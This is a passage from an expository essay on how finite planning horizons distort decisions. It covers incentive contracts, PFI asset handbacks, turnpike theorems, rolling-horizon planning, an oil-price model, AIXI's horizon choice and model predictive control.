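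In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) prove a more general result about this kind of substitution. In their model, a worker divides effort between producing output, which the employer can measure, and looking after an asset, whose value the employer cannot measure. For a fixed wage, the worker will willingly do a certain amount of work, split however the employer likes. But any bonus for output makes an hour of production pay better than an hour of maintenance, so the worker stops maintaining the asset altogether. If the employer owns the asset and both tasks matter enough, the best contract has no bonus at all.

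For example, suppose a mechanic will work 10 hours for a fixed wage, and each of two tasks produces a benefit equal to the square root of the hours spent on it. Splitting the time equally yields $\sqrt{5} + \sqrt{5} = 4.47$. With a bonus for output, the mechanic might work 14 hours, all of them on production, which yields $\sqrt{14} = 3.74$. The employer gets less benefit even though the mechanic works longer, and also has to pay the bonus.

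The result assumes that the tasks compete fully for the worker's effort and that the worker will do some maintenance without a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that if the first assumption is relaxed, some bonus may be worthwhile, though always a smaller one than an independent contractor would get. As for the second, a mechanic with some pride in the job may well do unrewarded maintenance, but a company that maximizes profit up to a cutoff won't, so removing its rewards would not preserve the asset.

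In that case the owner can transfer the asset itself. An independent contractor who owns the equipment bears any loss in its value, so a strong reward for output no longer leads to neglect of the equipment. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why American fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. A public authority that wants a school or hospital back at the end of a contract can't use this solution.

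British authorities have met this problem on a large scale under the private finance initiative (PFI). A private company builds a school, road or hospital and maintains it for 25 to 30 years, and in most cases the public authority then takes it over. *Managing PFI assets and services as contracts end* (2020), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, explains that companies have an incentive to limit maintenance in the final years because they can pay out the savings to investors. The incentive is stronger when repairs cost more than the penalty for not doing them. After the contract ends, authorities have few ways to get unfinished repairs done.

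The National Audit Office surveyed authorities with contracts that had ended or would end within seven years, and received 75 responses. About a quarter said their contract contained nothing about how, or in what condition, the company should return the asset, so those contracts had no terminal constraint. Measurement was also a problem, as 35 per cent lacked sufficient rights of access to monitor maintenance properly and half did not keep a register of the assets. The companies were responsible for reporting on their own performance. Of nine authorities that had already taken assets back, four were dissatisfied with their condition. Nine cases are too few to show how often companies let buildings decline, and an authority may be dissatisfied for other reasons. But the incentive and the gaps in measurement are those that are dangerous according to the theory.

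Because the companies know the handback date, they can also put off repairs until shortly before the final inspection. Andrews and Vladimirsky analyse processes that have the same probability of ending after each step. The terminal value then counts at every step, weighted by that probability. A contractor with a 10 per cent chance of handing a building back each year would have a reason to keep it in fair condition throughout, but few investors would finance a hospital on those terms.

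The British government has concentrated on better measurement. After 52 reviews of expiring contracts, the Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *PFI Expiry Health Check Learnings Report 20/21* advised authorities to start preparing at least seven years before a contract ends, improve their data on the condition of assets and clarify the handback terms. The Authority also warned that the transfer would be more complicated under contracts where the public body pays a market-based residual value for the asset, which is effectively a salvage reward.

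## When a longer horizon removes the problem and when it does not

A terminal value or a required stock works well only if the planner knows roughly what the leftover resources will be worth or how much later users will need. A planner who doesn't know can move the cutoff further away instead. A ministry deciding which power stations to build this year could plan for 60 years rather than 20, hoping that year 60 is too distant to affect the decision.

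Dutta (1991), in *On Specifying the Parameters of a Development Plan*, distinguishes two properties that a planner with a fixed horizon would want. Insensitivity means that early decisions hardly change when the planner lengthens an already long horizon. Continuity means that, as the horizon lengthens, early decisions approach those of the best plan with no cutoff. A planner needs to check both, because early decisions can stabilize without approaching those of the best plan.

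The discounted cake has both properties. With 100 units and $\beta = 0.95$, the person eats 12.5 units in the first year if the horizon is 10 years, 7.8 if it is 20, 5.4 if it is 50 and 5.03 if it is 100. Without a cutoff they eat 5.

### A dispute about early consumption

These questions arose in national development planning. Planners in the 1960s had to choose both a horizon and how much capital to leave at the end of it, and both choices were arbitrary.

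In 1962 Sukhamoy Chakravarty studied a simple economy where capital grows by a constant factor $b$ each period, apart from what people consume. According to Dutta, he found that early consumption depended more on the length of the horizon than on the required final stock, and expected the same of more general models. In 1966 Maneschi tried other parameter values in the same model and found that early consumption was sensitive to the final stock after all.

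A version with logarithmic utility, no discounting and 100 units of starting capital shows how both could be right. The table gives first-year consumption.

| Growth of capital | 20 years, nothing required | 40 years, nothing required | 20 years, 100 units required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 5.0 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 2% a year | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Doubling the horizon halves first-year consumption in both economies. The effect of the required stock depends on how fast capital grows. At 10 per cent a year, 0.15 units set aside today grow to one unit in 20 years, so meeting the requirement takes little capital. At 2 per cent, it takes 0.67 units, and the requirement has a larger effect than extending the horizon by 20 years.

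Dutta blames the inconclusive debate on its reliance on numerical examples. A general answer needed a proof.

### Why a longer horizon raises investment

Brock gave the first such proof in 1971, and Mitra reached the same results from weaker assumptions in 1983. The economy has a single good, such as corn, which people can eat or plant. Nothing grows if nobody plants anything, and planting more never reduces the harvest. Each additional unit planted adds no more to the harvest than the one before, and each additional unit eaten adds less utility than the one before. Technology and tastes may change over the years, as long as the planner knows how they will change.

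If nobody has to leave any corn at the end, adding a year to the horizon never reduces planting in any year that the longer and shorter plans share. Planting also can't exceed the corn people would have if they ate nothing. So as the horizon grows, planting in each early year approaches a fixed level.

In *Dynamic Optimization on a Non-Convex Feasible Set*, Mitra and Ray (1984) prove the main step by swapping the ends of two plans. The best eleven-year plan has to keep some corn for year 11, say 40 units, so its first ten years are the best ten-year plan that leaves 40 units. Call this ten-year plan B, and let A be the best ten-year plan that leaves nothing.

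Suppose that B had less corn planted than A in some year. B ends with more, so it must later overtake A. In the year when it does, A starts with more corn than B and plants less, so people eat more under A than under B. We can then form two new plans, one that follows A up to that year and then switches to B, and one that does the reverse. Together, the new plans provide as much food as the old ones, but in the year of the switch their portions are closer in size. Since each additional unit of food adds less utility, dividing the same total more equally gives more utility overall. At least one new plan must therefore beat the old plan that leaves the same final stock, which is impossible because each old plan was the best for its final stock. So B never has less corn planted than A.

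Brock and Mitra's result also holds when the plan must leave a required final stock, as long as the requirement is not too large. In Mitra and Ray's version, it must be smaller than the stock that the very long plan would keep. Any such requirement stops affecting the early decisions if the horizon is long enough. A planner who isn't sure what to require at the cutoff can therefore make a poor choice less harmful by moving the cutoff later.

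The assumption about harvests excludes increasing returns, which are common in development. A railway, for example, may be worth little until it reaches the coast. Mitra and Ray drop the assumption and obtain a weaker result, because several plans may now tie for best. They show only that for every best plan with the shorter horizon, there is *some* best plan with the longer horizon that invests at least as much in every shared period. In one of their examples, the planner can invest either 3 units or 1 in the first period and get the same total utility. A planner who has to leave more at the end may then invest less at the start by picking a different one of the tied plans.

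### How long is long enough

None of these proofs gives the number of years the horizon must cover. Dutta remarks that the result would have little practical use if the first three decisions settled only with a horizon of three million periods. He knew of no general rate at which the decisions settle and expected the rate to depend heavily on the model.

An example that can be solved exactly supports this. In Cai and Nitta (2008), in *Limit of the Solutions for the Finite Horizon Problems*, planting $k$ units yields a harvest of $k^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and utility is logarithmic. Their solution implies that with $n$ periods left people eat the following share of the harvest:

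$$\frac{1-\alpha\beta}{1-(\alpha\beta)^{n}}.$$

This is the discounted cake formula with $\alpha\beta$ in place of $\beta$. The horizon a planner needs depends only on $\alpha\beta$.

| αβ | Share eaten at first, no cutoff | Horizon that gets within 1% of that share |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 66.7% | 5 periods |
| 0.9 | 10% | 44 periods |
| 0.99 | 1% | 460 periods |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 4,613 periods |

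*Conditions for the Existence of Planning Horizons* deals with discounted problems in which the planner has finitely many options at each date, such as whether to replace a machine. If costs don't grow too fast, some finite horizon gives exactly the same first decision as a best plan without a cutoff. A planner can know that such a horizon exists without knowing its length. *The turnpike property in finite-dimensional nonlinear optimal control* (2014) likewise leaves open how to tell in practice whether a given horizon is long enough.

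### The turnpike

The early years of a long plan settle down because the stock stays near a single level for most of the plan. *Dissipativity and optimal control* (Grüne, 2021) illustrates this with a company whose investment of $x$ units returns $5x^{0.34}$ after one period. The owner spends whatever they don't reinvest, with logarithmic utility and no discounting. They can sustain the highest spending per period by keeping about 2.23 units invested.

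The next table follows three best plans that start with 0.5 units.

| Units invested | 5-period plan | 10-period plan | 20-period plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one period | 1.33 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| After two periods | 1.82 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| At the highest point | 1.92 | 2.21 | 2.23 |
| Two periods before the end | 1.92 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| One period before the end | 1.58 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
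| At the end | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The five-period plan is too short to get near 2.23, and the other plans differ mainly in how long they stay near it. With 20 periods, investment is more than 5 per cent away from 2.23 at the first four dates and the last three. The same would be true with 1,000 periods. Grüne defines the turnpike property as the condition that, for any given margin, the time a best plan spends outside it has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the horizon.

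The name "turnpike" comes from the economists Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow, whose explanation Trélat and Zuazua (2025) quote in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*. A driver going a long way will detour to reach the turnpike, an American toll motorway, and leave it only near the destination, but on a short trip the back roads may be quicker. In *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, Faulwasser and Grüne (2020) trace early observations of the same pattern to Ramsey in 1928 and von Neumann in 1938.

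For one important class of problems, Trélat and Zuazua prove a precise bound. The stock changes in proportion to itself and to the planner's actions, those actions can steer it to any level, and costs rise with the square of the distance from a target. If $D$ is how far the start and the required end are from the turnpike, added together, then the distance from the turnpike at time $t$ is at most

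$$C\,D\left(e^{-\nu t} + e^{-\nu (T-t)}\right).$$

The constants $C$ and $\nu$ depend on the system but not on $T$. The first exponential is the effect of the starting point, which fades over time, and the second is the effect of the end, which grows as the cutoff approaches. Moving the cutoff from year 50 to year 100 makes the second term much smaller in year 1, but in year 99 it is as large as it was in year 49 with the earlier cutoff.

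A longer horizon postpones the final run-down but doesn't prevent it. Grüne's owner ends with nothing invested whether the horizon is 5 periods or 1,000. If the 20-round fishery had 100 rounds instead, its owner would take half the fish in each of the first 99 and all of them in the last. A longer horizon does help a ministry that uses only the first few years of its plan. But if a state extends a company's fishing licence from 20 years to 100, the company still empties the lake, under a later generation of managers.

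*Partial Exponential Turnpike Phenomenon in Linear-Convex Optimal Control* (2026) notes that, without the standard assumptions, plans with different starting points may have different turnpikes, and sometimes no single steady level attracts all the best plans. A fishery that cannot recover once its stock falls below some critical size could behave this way. A longer horizon would then lead to careful management of a healthy stock but would not help one that had already collapsed.

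### The cake that nobody should start

Without discounting, an exhaustible stock has no turnpike. In an example that Dutta takes from Gale (1967), a person with 100 units and a horizon of $T$ years eats $100/T$ a year, so the stock falls in a straight line from 100 to zero. The stock is between 45 and 55 units for a tenth of the horizon, whether the horizon is 10 years or 10,000, so the time outside that range grows without limit as the horizon lengthens.

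The example satisfies all of Brock and Mitra's assumptions, and their result about investment holds. A longer horizon makes the person save more in every year that both horizons include, and the first year's portion converges to zero as the horizon grows. The numbers below use a square-root utility.

| Horizon | Eaten each year | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 | 31.6 |
| 100 years | 1 | 100 |
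| 10,000 years | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| The limit of these plans | 0 | 0 |

Each plan has a higher total than the one before, but the plans approach one that leaves the cake untouched forever, which is as bad as having no cake. The first portion is insensitive to the horizon only in absolute terms. Going from 100 years to 200 reduces it by just half a unit, but that is half the portion, and every later doubling halves it again.

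Without discounting, no endless plan is best, so the finite plans have no best plan to approach as the horizon grows. Economists usually compare undiscounted endless plans by their running totals of utility, because the full totals may both be infinite. A best plan would have to satisfy the Euler equation, which without discounting requires eating the same portion every year. Any positive portion eventually uses up the cake, and eating nothing is worse than any plan that includes a single bite.

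Brock and Mitra proved that in a one-good economy, the finite plans approach the best endless plan whenever one exists. Cai and Nitta give a condition that a planner can check without first knowing that a best endless plan exists. The utility lost in going from the finite plans to their limit must be negligible compared with the total utility. The cake example fails this condition because almost all of the utility is lost.

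Cai and Nitta's formula also helps explain why corn behaves differently from cake. The cake is the case $\alpha = 1$, because a unit saved is still one unit next year. Planting 1 per cent more corn raises the next harvest by only $\alpha$ per cent, the one after by $\alpha^2$ per cent, and so on. With $\alpha = 1/3$, the effect after five harvests is less than half a hundredth of a per cent for each extra 1 per cent planted, so adding a distant year to the horizon gives people almost no further reason to plant more today. Saving 1 per cent more cake makes 1 per cent more available in every later year, so each year added to the horizon strengthens the reason to save by the same amount.

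Growth alone doesn't guarantee a sensible limit. In the economy with constant growth, first-year consumption was 100 divided by the number of years at both 2 and 10 per cent growth, so it also goes to zero as the horizon lengthens. But that result depends on the utility function. If utility is $-1/c$, which makes low consumption much worse, first-year consumption at 10 per cent growth never falls below about 4.7 per cent of capital, however long the horizon. Changing the utility function in this way doesn't help with the undiscounted cake, because the best finite plan is to eat equal portions under any utility function with diminishing benefits. Unlike a growing stock, a cake can't support any constant level of consumption for ever.

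Discounting does solve this problem, as the portions at the start of this section showed. But lengthening the horizon only brings the plan closer to the best plan under the endless objective, which for the discounted cake still means eating nearly all of it within a century.

### More than one good

Real economies have many kinds of capital, and Dutta shows that the result about investment fails when the planner can choose between them. In one example, people enjoy one good only in odd-numbered periods and another only in even-numbered ones, and they enjoy consumption more the later it comes. The planner can convert one good into the other only at the start. The best plan is to convert everything into the good people will want in the last period, so adding one period reverses the first decision, however long the horizon already is.

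Another of Dutta's examples is more worrying for a planner, because a best endless plan exists but every optimal finite plan starts with the wrong choice. An economy can invest in a good that provides one unit of consumption per period forever, or in one that provides nothing until people cash it in. Cashing in at date $t$ yields more than $t$ units, and nothing afterwards. With any cutoff, the best plan is to choose the second good and cash it in at the last moment. Without a cutoff, the steady good is better because its running total eventually overtakes any single payout. A planner who kept lengthening the horizon would see the same first decision every time and might conclude that it was right.

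Both examples are artificial, and reasonable conditions exclude them. In *Sensitivity of optimal paths with respect to horizon length*, Maćkowiak shows that insensitivity and continuity hold with many goods if the economy could sustain the required final stock and total utility satisfies a continuity condition. The continuity condition in effect limits how much the very distant future can matter.

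Dutta also proves that, under fairly general conditions, average utility per period converges as the horizon grows, even when the decisions do not. This is useful to a planner who cares about the average, but it does little to protect a stock. In the fishery, the fish are gone at the end of both the 20-round and the 100-round plan, even though the average catch per round falls from $0.525k$ to $0.505k$, approaching the $0.5k$ of an owner who conserves forever.

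## What happens when the horizon moves forward

An owner with a fixed horizon empties the lake in the last year, however late that year comes. With a receding horizon, the planner carries out only the first year of each $T$-year plan, then makes a new one for the remaining stock. The planner never reaches the last year because the cutoff stays the same distance ahead.

Economists often call this rolling planning. Spiro traces the first formal account to Steven Goldman's 1968 article *Optimal Growth and Continual Planning Revision*. Goldman returned to the subject in *Sequential Planning and Continual Planning Revision* (1969). Outside theory, companies regularly revise their business plans, and the US Social Security trustees publish a new 75-year forecast of the program's finances every year.

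If the rules of the problem stay the same, a planner with a receding horizon acts every year as a fixed-horizon planner would in the first year of a $T$-year plan. The planner repeats that first step every year, so how well the method works depends on whether the step is a good one.

### A cake that loses a tenth every year

Suppose a person has 100 units of cake, a ten-year window and no discounting. In year 1 they plan to eat 10 units a year until the cake runs out. They eat the first 10 and then spread the remaining 90 over ten new years, which makes 9 units a year. In year 3 the portion falls to 8.1. Nine tenths of the cake survives each year, so the amount left after $t$ years is

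$$100 \times 0.9^{t}.$$

That leaves 34.9 units after ten years, whereas a fixed cutoff would have left none. After fifty years, 0.5 units remain. Every plan would use up all the units by its final year, but the person never reaches that year. They also mispredict how much they will eat, expecting in year 1 to eat 10 units in year 10 but actually eating 3.9.

The next table adds discounting, with $\beta = 0.95$ and logarithmic utility.

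| Window | Eaten in year 1 | Left after 10 years | Left after 50 years | Equally good cake with no cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 22.1 | 8.2 | 0.0004 | 10.2 |
| 10 years | 12.5 | 26.4 | 0.13 | 52.7 |
| 20 years | 7.8 | 44.4 | 1.7 | 88.4 |
| 40 years | 5.7 | 55.4 | 5.2 | 99.0 |
| No cutoff | 5.0 | 59.9 | 7.7 | 100 |

The last column measures the damage by the person's own discounted utility. A ten-year window is as bad for them as losing almost half the cake and then planning perfectly with the rest. Each time they plan, they ignore everything beyond year 10, which carries about 60 per cent of the weight they put on the future. With a 40-year window they ignore 13 per cent, and the loss is equivalent to one unit of cake.

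The person eats a constant share of the remaining cake each year, as would a more impatient person with no cutoff, so someone who saw only the portions could not detect the window. With a ten-year window, a $\beta$ of 0.95 produces the same behaviour as a $\beta$ of 0.875 without one. Spiro suggests that studies of saving may therefore have mistaken short planning windows for impatience.

### Stocks that regrow

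In the 20-round fishery, a window of two rounds is enough to protect the fish. The best plan is then to take half the stock now and all of it in the next round. But after the owner takes half, the stock recovers to its full size and the window moves forward, so the owner makes the same plan again and keeps putting off the round that would empty the fishery. With a window of one round, the owner takes the whole stock in the first round.

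Over 20 rounds, the owner with the two-round window catches $10k$ fish, compared with $10.5k$ for an owner who plans all 20 rounds in advance. Giving up that last $0.5k$ keeps the fishery alive. But this owner has to ignore that the game ends after round 20, because an owner who shortened the window to one round for the last round would take everything. A company whose fishing licence expires on a known date has an incentive to shorten its window like this. The state could prevent it by adding a year to the licence every year, so that the company always had several years left.

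Short windows also work well for the company in the previous section, whose best steady investment is 2.23 units. If the owner replans every period with a window of five, investment settles at 2.20, although each plan ends with nothing invested. With a window of three it settles at 1.97, and with a window of two at 1.43. Even then, the owner's steady spending is only about 3 per cent below the maximum. Spiro reports that earlier studies of rolling plans for capital found the same pattern, with capital growing slightly more slowly towards a slightly lower level.

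When the benefits of an action arrive slowly, a receding window that is a little too short can be much worse than a fixed horizon. In the earlier example, a dam repair costs £5 million and saves £2 million a year. An owner with a fixed 30-year horizon would pay for it in any of the first 28 years. An owner with a receding two-year window would never pay for it, because they would only ever count £4 million of savings.

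### Always next year

With some growing stocks, a receding horizon causes the opposite failure, in which the stock is never used. Suppose 100 units grow by 10 per cent a year, each unit consumed adds the same utility however much a person has already consumed, and there is no discounting. With a five-year window, consuming everything now yields 100 units and waiting until the fifth year yields 146.4, so the person waits. A year later they have 110 units, and the best plan is to consume 161.1 units in year 6, so they wait again. After 50 years the stock has grown to about 11,700 units and they have consumed nothing.

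A person with a fixed five-year horizon would have consumed the 146.4 units in year 5. The pressure to use everything before the cutoff ruins the fishery, but without it this stock would never be used.

The example depends on constant utility per unit and on growth that outweighs discounting, which here means a $\beta$ above 0.909. With logarithmic utility, the person would consume a fixed share of the stock every year. With an 11-year window, they would consume one eleventh, and the stock would grow back to its previous size. The stock would grow over time with a longer window and shrink with a shorter one.

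Lattimore and Hutter give an example of the same failure without a resource. An agent can collect a single reward worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. If it looks two steps ahead, it always prefers to wait one more step for a slightly larger reward, so it never collects any. An agent that discounts at a constant rate eventually stops waiting. With a discount factor of 0.9, it waits two steps and takes 3/4. Programs that play games like chess often search a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter note that these programs rarely fail badly, presumably because few strategic games reward endless delay.

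They also prove that a planner is sure to stick to its plans in every environment only if the relative weight of any two future dates stays the same as time passes. A ten-year window breaks this rule. In 2030 it gives 2039 full weight and 2040 none, but in 2031 it weights them equally. A fixed cutoff obeys the rule because each future date keeps the same weight as time passes. Discounting at a constant rate also obeys it, and is the only schedule based purely on distance from the present that does.

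*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes changes of plan to bad planning, in which an agent wrongly predicts its own actions, and avoids such changes by giving the agent a fixed lifetime. But a fixed lifetime gives the agent no reason to preserve anything past the cutoff. Constant discounting avoids both problems but requires the endless calculation that the planner wanted to avoid.

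A long window makes the dilemma less serious. Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss from changing plans cannot exceed the total change in the weights from one step to the next, apart from an arbitrarily small error. If a planner with $\beta = 0.95$ cuts off its discounted weights after ten years, the weight falls from about 0.6 to zero at the cutoff. With a 100-year window, it falls from only 0.006.

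An agent that knows it will change its mind could also plan around its later choices, as if other players in a game were making them. In the example with the growing reward, a two-step agent that expects to collect at the next step will wait, and one that expects to wait again will collect now. This allows two consistent patterns, one in which the agent is willing to collect at odd steps and one in which it is willing to collect at even steps. The agent does better by waiting once and taking 2/3, but the theory also allows the other pattern. Lattimore and Hutter consider this ambiguity another reason to use consistent weights from the start.

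### The horizon of an ideal agent

The same question arises for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. AIXI does not know what environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate, giving more weight to simpler ones. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward up to some horizon. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes that horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model.

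If people knew how long they would run the agent, they could use its lifetime as a fixed horizon, but in practice they often decide how long to run it based on how well it performs. An infinite horizon avoids having to choose a cutoff but can lead to endless postponement. The paper's example is an agent that earns $k^2$ days of holiday by working $k$ days in a row and is rewarded only for holidays. An agent with 110 days to live does best to work for 10 days and rest for 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would give it only about 73 days of holiday. The longer the agent lives, the longer it should work first, so an immortal agent works forever and receives no reward.

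An agent that plans over a window of fixed length can keep changing its mind and never act, as Hutter (2006) shows in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* with an example much like the growing reward above. A window that grows with the agent's age can also cause problems. According to *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, an agent that plans up to step $k^2$ when it is at step $k$ can perform very poorly. Some growth still seems natural, since people aged $k$ rarely plan more than about $k$ years ahead.

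Hutter's alternative gives each time step a permanent weight, such as $1/(k(k+1))$ for step $k$. At step $k$, half of the remaining weight lies in the next $k$ steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it ages. Because the weights never change, it has no reason to revise its plans.

In the cake example, growing foresight leaves less for the near future than a moving window does, but more for the distant future. With these weights and logarithmic utility, a person eats half the cake in year 1, a third of the remainder in year 2, a quarter in year 3 and so on. They have 9.1 units left after ten years, 2.0 after fifty and 1.0 after a hundred. Someone who doesn't discount the future but has a moving ten-year window has 34.9 units left after ten years, 0.5 after fifty and 0.003 after a hundred.

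*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) tested similar weights on a simulated agent that already knew its environment. The agent's growing foresight affected when it collected distant rewards. Under hyperbolic discounting, where the weights fall quickly at first and then more slowly, the agent sometimes procrastinated.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* leaves open how much the choice of horizon matters. The exact horizon may be unimportant as long as it is very large and simple to describe, or choosing it may turn out to be a central problem for planning in any AI system.

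### Oil owners who look forty years ahead

Spiro uses receding horizons to explain a puzzle about the prices of oil, gas and metals. Hotelling's rule predicts that these prices, net of extraction costs, will rise at the rate of interest. But an average price for 57 commodities was flat or falling for most of the twentieth century, and studies found little sign of the predicted link with interest rates. Around 2000, many prices began to rise sharply.

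In his model, owners know everything about the next $T$ years and nothing about what follows. They place no value on what remains after $T$ years, and they replan every year. The earlier owner with 1,000 million barrels and a fixed 30-year horizon left 400 million in the ground. With a receding horizon, the same owner extracts the most profitable amount, 20 million a year, for about 20 years, until only 600 million remain. From then on, 30 years of extraction at the full rate would use up more than the whole stock, so the owner has to ration it in each new plan. Extraction falls year after year, the price rises, and the owner gradually extracts the 400 million barrels that stayed in the ground under the fixed horizon.

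While scarcity lies beyond the planning horizon, the price depends only on demand and extraction costs. It stays constant, or falls if extraction technology improves. Once the horizon moves far enough forward to include the scarcity, the price rises faster than it would have if the owners had planned without a cutoff, because they have already extracted too much.

The owners also get no warning in the early years, when extraction and the price stay constant, as they expected. An owner who expected the price to follow Hotelling's rule, without realizing that everyone else had a short window, would be wrong every year. The short-window owners' forecasts start to fail only when scarcity enters the window, and each new plan then calls for less extraction than the one before. Owners who learn from their mistakes would therefore change course only after using oil they could have saved.

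An end value lowers extraction but leaves it constant until scarcity appears. Suppose the owners believe that any barrel left after a 30-year window will be worth $100. At 5 per cent interest, that $100 is worth about $22 today, so they extract somewhat less each year than they would without an end value. Because the window keeps moving, the $100 is always 30 years away, and extraction stays at the same lower level for longer. Even a large overestimate leaves the trend flat as long as the guess doesn't change. The owners' forecasts become less accurate, however, because they now expect extraction to fall over each window, and at first it doesn't.

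Spiro fitted a more detailed version of the model to the oil market from 1949 to 2009, with data on capital, labour, technology and other energy sources. He set the initial stock at 2.56 trillion barrels, the sum of the oil consumed over the period and the reserves reported in 2010. He first estimated the window at about 40 years, based on how close 56 commodities were to exhaustion when their prices tended to rise. Fitting the model to the oil price gave 38 years.

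With a 40-year window, the model's price drifts down after the Second World War and climbs steeply from 1998, as the real price did. Scarcity adds nothing to the price before 1998 and accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of it by the end of the period. With an infinite horizon, the price starts to rise 40 to 45 years too early. Neither version reproduces the oil shocks of the 1970s, which Spiro attributes to wars, monopoly power and other causes outside the model.

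The fit is suggestive, but the window was chosen partly to match the prices it is supposed to explain. The calibration also assumes that owners in 1949 knew how much oil people would find by 2010. Unexpected demand from China could account for the rise after 1998, although Spiro objects that it wouldn't explain why prices had been flat before. Taken at face value, the model also predicted that the price would keep rising, but it more than halved within a year of the paper appearing in 2014. Spiro had allowed for this possibility, since new discoveries or technology could push scarcity back beyond the window.

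If owners do plan like this, the loss of welfare looks surprisingly small. In Spiro's simulations, it stayed below 3 per cent compared with an infinite horizon, and was usually well below that. This holds for discount rates of 3 to 7 per cent, windows of at least 20 years, people who don't mind uneven consumption too much, and stocks large enough that extraction doesn't fall for at least 50 years. The person with the cake lost about 12 per cent with a 20-year window. That person overeats from the first year, whereas extraction costs limit how much the oil owners take early on.

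The result depends heavily on discounting. In one simulation, more than 60 years pass before people have less of the resource than they would have had under an infinite horizon. A loss after 60 years has a weight of about 0.17 at a discount rate of 3 per cent and 0.02 at 7 per cent, so the total can be small even if the people alive then lose a lot. Spiro finds larger losses when he measures them from the point at which scarcity appears. He adds that a price that doesn't reflect scarcity gives nobody a reason to look for a substitute until late, which could be a serious harm in itself.

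### How engineers keep repeated plans stable

Engineers use receding horizons to run industrial plants, vehicles and energy systems, a method called model predictive control. *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients* (Msaad and McAllister, 2026) distinguishes two versions. A tracking controller keeps a system close to a target, such as a set temperature. An economic controller minimizes a cost directly, such as the energy bill, and the best way to do that may not involve a steady target.

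A controller can fail even if each of its plans is the best available. A driver who plans only three seconds ahead, for example, may reach a speed at which stopping takes five seconds. By the time a wall is close enough to enter the driver's plans, no plan avoids it. Engineers want guarantees that each step will leave the controller with an acceptable plan at the next step, and that the system will reach its target rather than keep delaying.

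The standard method provides both by adding a terminal constraint and a terminal cost. The constraint requires every plan to end in a region where a simple, known rule can keep the system safe. After carrying out the first step, the controller can always form an acceptable new plan by keeping the rest of the old one and adding one step of the simple rule.

The terminal cost is at least as large as the cost of following the simple rule from the end of the plan onward. The new plan then costs no more than the old one did, minus what the controller has just paid for the first step. If $V(x)$ is the cost of the best plan from position $x$, $\ell$ is the cost of the first step and $x^{+}$ is the next position, then

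$$V(x^{+}) \le V(x) - \ell.$$

In a tracking problem, every step spent away from the target adds to the cost. The planned cost can't fall below zero, so the controller can't delay indefinitely and has to approach the target. Lattimore and Hutter's agent could wait forever because waiting carried no penalty.

These additions have drawbacks. Someone has to find the safe region and the simple rule in advance. *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* (2026) notes that a terminal constraint also tends to reduce the range of starting positions from which the controller works, unless the window is long. According to *On Piecewise Quadratic Terminal Costs for MPC* (2026), engineers often leave out the terminal conditions and use a long window instead.

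A long window is enough under certain conditions. For tracking, the controller must be able to return the system to its target at a cost that isn't too large compared with the cost of being away from it. For economic control, Msaad and McAllister report that the known guarantees rely on a similar condition plus the turnpike property. *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation* (2022) notes that economic controllers can perform far from optimally in general, but their loss in average performance vanishes as the window grows if the best long-run behaviour is a steady state. The undiscounted cake-eating problem has no turnpike, so these guarantees do not cover it.

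The window length a controller needs varies. In a simulation in *A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients*, a controller without terminal conditions needed a 20-step window to perform about as well as a controller that had them and a 6-step window. *Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control* (2026) studies a controller that decides how open to keep an economy during an epidemic. Each plan turns greedy near the end of its window, but the early part of the plan barely depends on the window's length, so the controller never carries out the greedy part, and its performance is stable with a window of at least 35 steps.

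Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, propose a compromise that needs no separately designed terminal cost. The controller plans $N$ steps at normal cost, then a tail of $M$ further steps whose costs it multiplies by a factor $\lambda$. If the tail is long enough, its unweighted cost falls at each step by at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the cost of the step just taken. Setting $\lambda$ to $1/\alpha$ or more makes the weighted cost fall by at least the full cost of that step, so the tail can serve as the terminal cost. With $\alpha = 0.25$, for example, the controller would multiply the tail's costs by at least 4.

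Perez and colleagues then show that the plan will reach the safe region even though no constraint requires it to. Suppose that every step outside the region costs at least $d$, and that the tail costs more than $b$ if it starts outside. They prove that if the $N$-step part of a best plan ends outside the region, the plan was never inside it before that point. Such a plan would therefore cost more than

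$$Nd + \lambda b.$$

So if the best plan from some starting position costs no more than this, its first $N$ steps must end inside the region. A larger $\lambda$ extends the guarantee to more starting positions, including any from which the controller can get close enough to the target in $N$ steps. A further result bounds how much worse the controller can do than one with an infinite horizon. The difficulty is finding $\alpha$ and the necessary tail length, which is straightforward mainly when engineers already know a rule that stabilizes the system.

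Msaad and McAllister's controller uses such a rule directly, even a mediocre one. It must end each plan at or near the position the existing rule would lead to. If it must end exactly there, its total cost never exceeds the cost of following the rule forever. In the fishery, the existing rule might be to take half the fish each round, which always leads back to a full stock. An owner who plans only one round ahead would then have to leave at least half the fish instead of taking them all.

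## How planning models handle the end of their horizon

Governments, power companies and manufacturers use optimization models to decide what to build, how much to produce and when to release stored water. Almost all of these models stop at a date their builders chose for convenience. The builders can measure how much the cutoff affects the results by running the same model with different rules for the last year.

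### The last year of a national plan

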